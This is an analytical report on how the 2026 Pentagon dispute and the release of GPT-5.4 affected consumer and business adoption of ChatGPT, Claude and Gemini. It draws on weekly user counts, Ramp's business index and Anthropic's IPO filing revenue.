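ChatGPT had more users in November 2026 than before the Pentagon contract, but those totals include both new and returning users, so they can't show whether the people who left came back. Among American businesses, Anthropic gained on OpenAI through March and passed it in April, the month after GPT-5.4 came out.

### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among consumers

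The most consistent series is OpenAI's count of ChatGPT's weekly users. It was above 900 million on 27 February, the day of the Pentagon deal. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reported on 30 July, using internal company data, that the count was about to reach one billion. By early November it was 1.2 billion, up 200 million in two months, according to figures from Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

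ChatGPT gained fewer than 20 million weekly users a month between the Pentagon deal and late July, then about 100 million a month in the early autumn. The boycott may not explain the slow growth in spring, because OpenAI had already missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 when it signed the contract. The faster growth followed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, so it is little evidence about the effect of GPT-5.4.

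The weekly total is also too coarse to show whether users came back. If a few hundred thousand Americans deleted ChatGPT in the first days of the boycott, neither their departure nor their return would show in the rounded total. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported in June that, by Sensor Tower's estimate, ChatGPT had reached one billion monthly users faster than any other app. That estimate is also too coarse, and it covers only the phone app.

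Daily deletions are a more sensitive measure, but Lee's figures ended on 3 March, when deletions were still rising. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* called the jump "a temporary sentiment shift", but its latest figures were from 2 March, so this was a prediction. It was plausible because people who delete an app in protest usually do it once. For the same reason, a later fall in deletions would not mean that anyone had come back. Reinstalls and renewed subscriptions would be better evidence of that.

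Claude's chart position is also weak evidence of whether users went back to ChatGPT. Within days of the deal, Alberto wrote that Claude was still first on iPhones and was now first on Android phones too. The charts mainly reflect recent downloads, so Claude could later lose that position without losing any users.

Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* argued that people who try Claude increasingly stay, citing the fall in churn that Apptopia had found by February. Nearly all of those users had arrived before the boycott. If users who arrived later also left at February's rate of 36% a month, about a quarter of them would remain after three months. People who downloaded Claude in protest might leave faster than people who came for its coding agent, though some would find that they preferred Claude.

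Two findings suggest that Claude kept part of its gain. The Ipsos surveys found more American adults using Claude in mid-March, a week after GPT-5.4 came out, than in early March. In November, Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) reported estimates that Claude's app had 8% as many users as ChatGPT's. Similarweb's figures for early March put the ratio at 4%, with 10 million daily users for Claude and 250.5 million for ChatGPT, while Sensor Tower's estimate at the time was below 2%. Claude's audience apparently grew relative to ChatGPT's over those eight months, but the two March estimates are too far apart to tell by how much.

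Sina also reports that Claude took 21.8% of "the money". This could mean 21.8% of what ChatGPT's app earned or of what all the ranked apps earned. Either way, Claude's app users seem unusually willing to pay.

Gemini took more of the consumer market than Claude did. In *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, Hale (June 2026) wrote that consumers were increasingly choosing its rival Gemini. (Apptopia had already put ChatGPT's share at 45.3% in January, so the two figures must measure different things.) eMarketer forecast that 36.6% of US internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude. Its analyst Nate Elliott said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

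Some of Gemini's new users may have come from the boycott, but Gemini was growing long before it. In December, International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) still put ChatGPT first, with Gemini and Claude both gaining quickly.

### Business customers

The best data series on businesses comes from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills. Its AI Index gives the share of US businesses on Ramp that pay each AI company in a given month. The figures below come from Ramp's reports, from *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) to *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, which covers April. A dash means the reports used here give no figure.

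| Month | Paying Anthropic | Anthropic's gain in the month (points) | Paying OpenAI | Paying for any AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 2.1 | 35.8% | 44.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | – | 36.8% | – |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 2.8 | 35.9% | 46.8% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 4.9 | about 35% | – |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 6.3 | 35.2% | 50.4% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 3.8 | 32.3% | 50.6% |

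In March, the month of the boycott and the release of GPT-5.4, Anthropic made its largest gain while OpenAI's share hardly moved. Most of Anthropic's new customers must therefore have been businesses that kept paying OpenAI or had not been paying it before. Many businesses already paid both, probably including about four in five of Anthropic's business customers. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reported in February that about 79% of OpenAI's customers on Ramp also paid Anthropic. Axios probably reversed the names, because 79% of OpenAI's 35.9% would be 28% of all businesses, and only 19.5% paid Anthropic.

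In April, by contrast, OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points while the share of businesses paying for any AI was almost flat, so more businesses stopped paying OpenAI than started or came back. This is the clearest sign in the series that businesses were leaving OpenAI, and it came after GPT-5.4 had been on sale for nearly four weeks. Some of them may have decided to leave in early March and let a paid month run out.

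Ramp's index counts a business as a customer whether it pays $20 or $2 million, so the figures would not change if a company moved most of its work back to OpenAI but kept a small Claude subscription. Axios noted that the index also misses workers who use free tools, whose inclusion would favour ChatGPT, and that Ramp's customers are more enthusiastic about technology than most businesses.

Early adopters also favoured Claude. In Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026), the company's economist, Ara Kharazian, reported that 66% of businesses backed by venture capital paid Anthropic and 59% paid OpenAI. Anthropic also led in information, professional services and finance, where its share was 52% and OpenAI's was 46%. OpenAI had courted finance more openly than any other industry on 5 March. OpenAI led in every other sector, but Kharazian expected those sectors to follow the early adopters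 within months. Still, when Anthropic took the lead, he published his reasons for remaining pessimistic about its long-term prospects, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

Other Ramp figures don't fit into this series. Digiday reports 56% for Anthropic and 84% for OpenAI in March, but those figures come from procurement data and count only organisations that already use a generative AI supplier. In June, Ramp changed its index to focus on how much businesses spend. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* describes the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%", but the share was 50.6% in April on the old index. Later shares are probably not comparable with the table.

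### Revenue and the cost of the designation

Anthropic's financial accounts became public on 26 October, when it filed to sell shares on the Nasdaq. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026).

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. That implies revenue of about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, so revenue in the three months after the dispute was nearly two and a half times that of the previous quarter.

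Very little of that can have come from people who cancelled ChatGPT. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that 80% of the half-year's revenue came from charges based on how much customers used the models. If a million people had moved to a $20-a-month Claude plan at the start of March and stayed until the end of June, they would have paid $80 million, or 0.5% of the half-year's revenue. Businesses paid the large sums. By 30 September, more than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months.

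The filing also describes products that could explain the growth without the Pentagon contract. Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January, and businesses adopted it faster than Claude Code at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Employers still pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user who doesn't write code, so most of Anthropic's revenue probably comes from programmers and software built on the API. GPT-5.4's spreadsheet tools were aimed at business users from whom Anthropic earned relatively little per person.

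Anthropic told investors that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's order and the designation, according to a passage quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) adds that the company expected possible harm to its reputation however the lawsuits end, and that customers might delay purchases or decide against them. Companies write such passages to warn investors about what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from being sued later. The quoted passages don't estimate how large the losses could be.

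Anthropic's direct loss was small. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $50 million per half-year, which is 0.3% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The Pentagon carried out its threat, and in June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could have lost more from other agencies and from contractors who avoided Claude as a precaution.

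Those indirect losses are hard to isolate because the government acted against Anthropic again in June. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company switched them off for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions. A business that hesitated to buy Claude that summer could have been worried about either action.

The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* mentions reports that OpenAI had missed some internal targets for revenue and users. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, replied that the company faced a "vertical wall of demand". The missed targets are weak evidence of a lasting boycott, because OpenAI's user growth had reportedly fallen short of its projections even before GPT-5.4 came out.

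### How much was due to GPT-5.4?

Within a week, OpenAI amended its contract, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and OpenAI released two models. GPT-5.4 mini and Lin's injunction followed later in March. Monthly data combine the effects of most of these events in one number. People also lose interest in a news story after a few weeks, so some would probably have returned to ChatGPT even if OpenAI had released nothing.

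A sound test would compare groups that got the same model but had seen different amounts of the news. It could compare countries, because GPT-5.4 came out worldwide while the dispute was mainly American. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 Americans who had stopped using ChatGPT returned each day before 5 March and 25 did afterwards, while in a country where the contract was hardly news the rate rose from 10 to 20. If the model was equally attractive in both places, it would explain 10 of the 15 extra Americans returning each day, and fading anger or the amendment could explain the other five.

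The comparison country would have to be chosen carefully. Alberto quotes a TechCrunch report that Claude was also the top free iPhone app in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Switzerland, so people there had evidently heard about the dispute, or had heard about Claude for some other reason.

OpenAI could run a better test with its own records. From 5 March, former Plus subscribers could get GPT-5.4 by paying again, but former free users had to wait another twelve days for even the mini version. Both groups saw the same headlines and the same amendment. If returns jumped on 5 March among former subscribers but not among former free users, the jump would be due to the model. However, people who once paid $20 a month probably need ChatGPT more and might have come back sooner anyway, so OpenAI would have to check, with only five days of data, that the two groups' return rates were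 moving together before the release.

Ramp could count how many of the companies that stopped paying OpenAI that spring later resumed. It could also compare defence contractors with similar companies that don't sell to the Pentagon, which would help separate the designation's effect from Claude's general popularity. Neither Ramp's index nor the Ipsos surveys were designed for such comparisons.

OpenAI's share of businesses on Ramp fell, when it should have risen or at least held steady if GPT-5.4 was winning customers back. Anthropic's monthly gain slowed from 6.3 points in March to 3.8 in April, which might be partly because of GPT-5.4. The model may also have kept some OpenAI customers who would otherwise have left, or persuaded existing ones to spend more.

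Jake, the product manager who writes The Release Notes, explains why a better model might not be enough to make a company switch. At beehiiv, the newsletter company where he works, a few engineers started using Claude Code, and the rest of the company followed. Staff then connected Claude to the firm's database and customer records, and shared instructions for common tasks. Moving to GPT-5.4 would have meant rebuilding all this for a small improvement, and he wrote that "we almost certainly won't switch". This is only one company, but any business that had built its work around one supplier would face the same kind of rebuilding. An individual who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails has much less to rebuild.

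### A lasting gain or a brief spike?

The best argument that the dispute helped Anthropic permanently is that businesses that try a product because of the news can end up staying for reasons like beehiiv's. Ramp's figures can support this argument. If Anthropic had kept gaining 2.8 points a month, as it did in January, it would have reached 27.9% of businesses in April. It reached 34.4%, and the publicity could explain the extra 6.5 points.

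However, the result depends entirely on the choice of January. Anthropic gained 4.9 points in February, and most of that month came before Hegseth's ultimatum. At February's pace, it would have reached 34.2% in April, almost exactly the real figure. The dispute may have brought some purchases forward from April to March, but the earlier acceleration is enough to explain Anthropic's April share. Axios had already credited Anthropic's coding product with the growth in January. Anthropic was also ahead in business spending on APIs by December 2025, with 40% to OpenAI's 27%, according to a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Axios cited.

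Later events also suggest that business customers cared more about the models than about the Pentagon contract. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because people disliked several of Anthropic's new models and GPT-6 Astra was impressive, though he also mentioned claims that usage dips in summer. If he is right, the goodwill Anthropic gained in March did not protect it when OpenAI's models improved.

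Claude had so few consumer users that even brief publicity could make a lasting difference. Alberto considered the boycott "a rounding error" for OpenAI but thought it had put Claude "on the map" for people outside AI circles. The mid-March survey and the November app estimates are consistent with that. But Claude had also been growing since its Super Bowl advertisement, and Anthropic released many products between March and November, so the dispute doesn't account for the whole increase. The dispute probably left Claude with a modest number of consumers who would not otherwise have tried it that spring, while ChatGPT lost far more market share to Gemini than to Claude.
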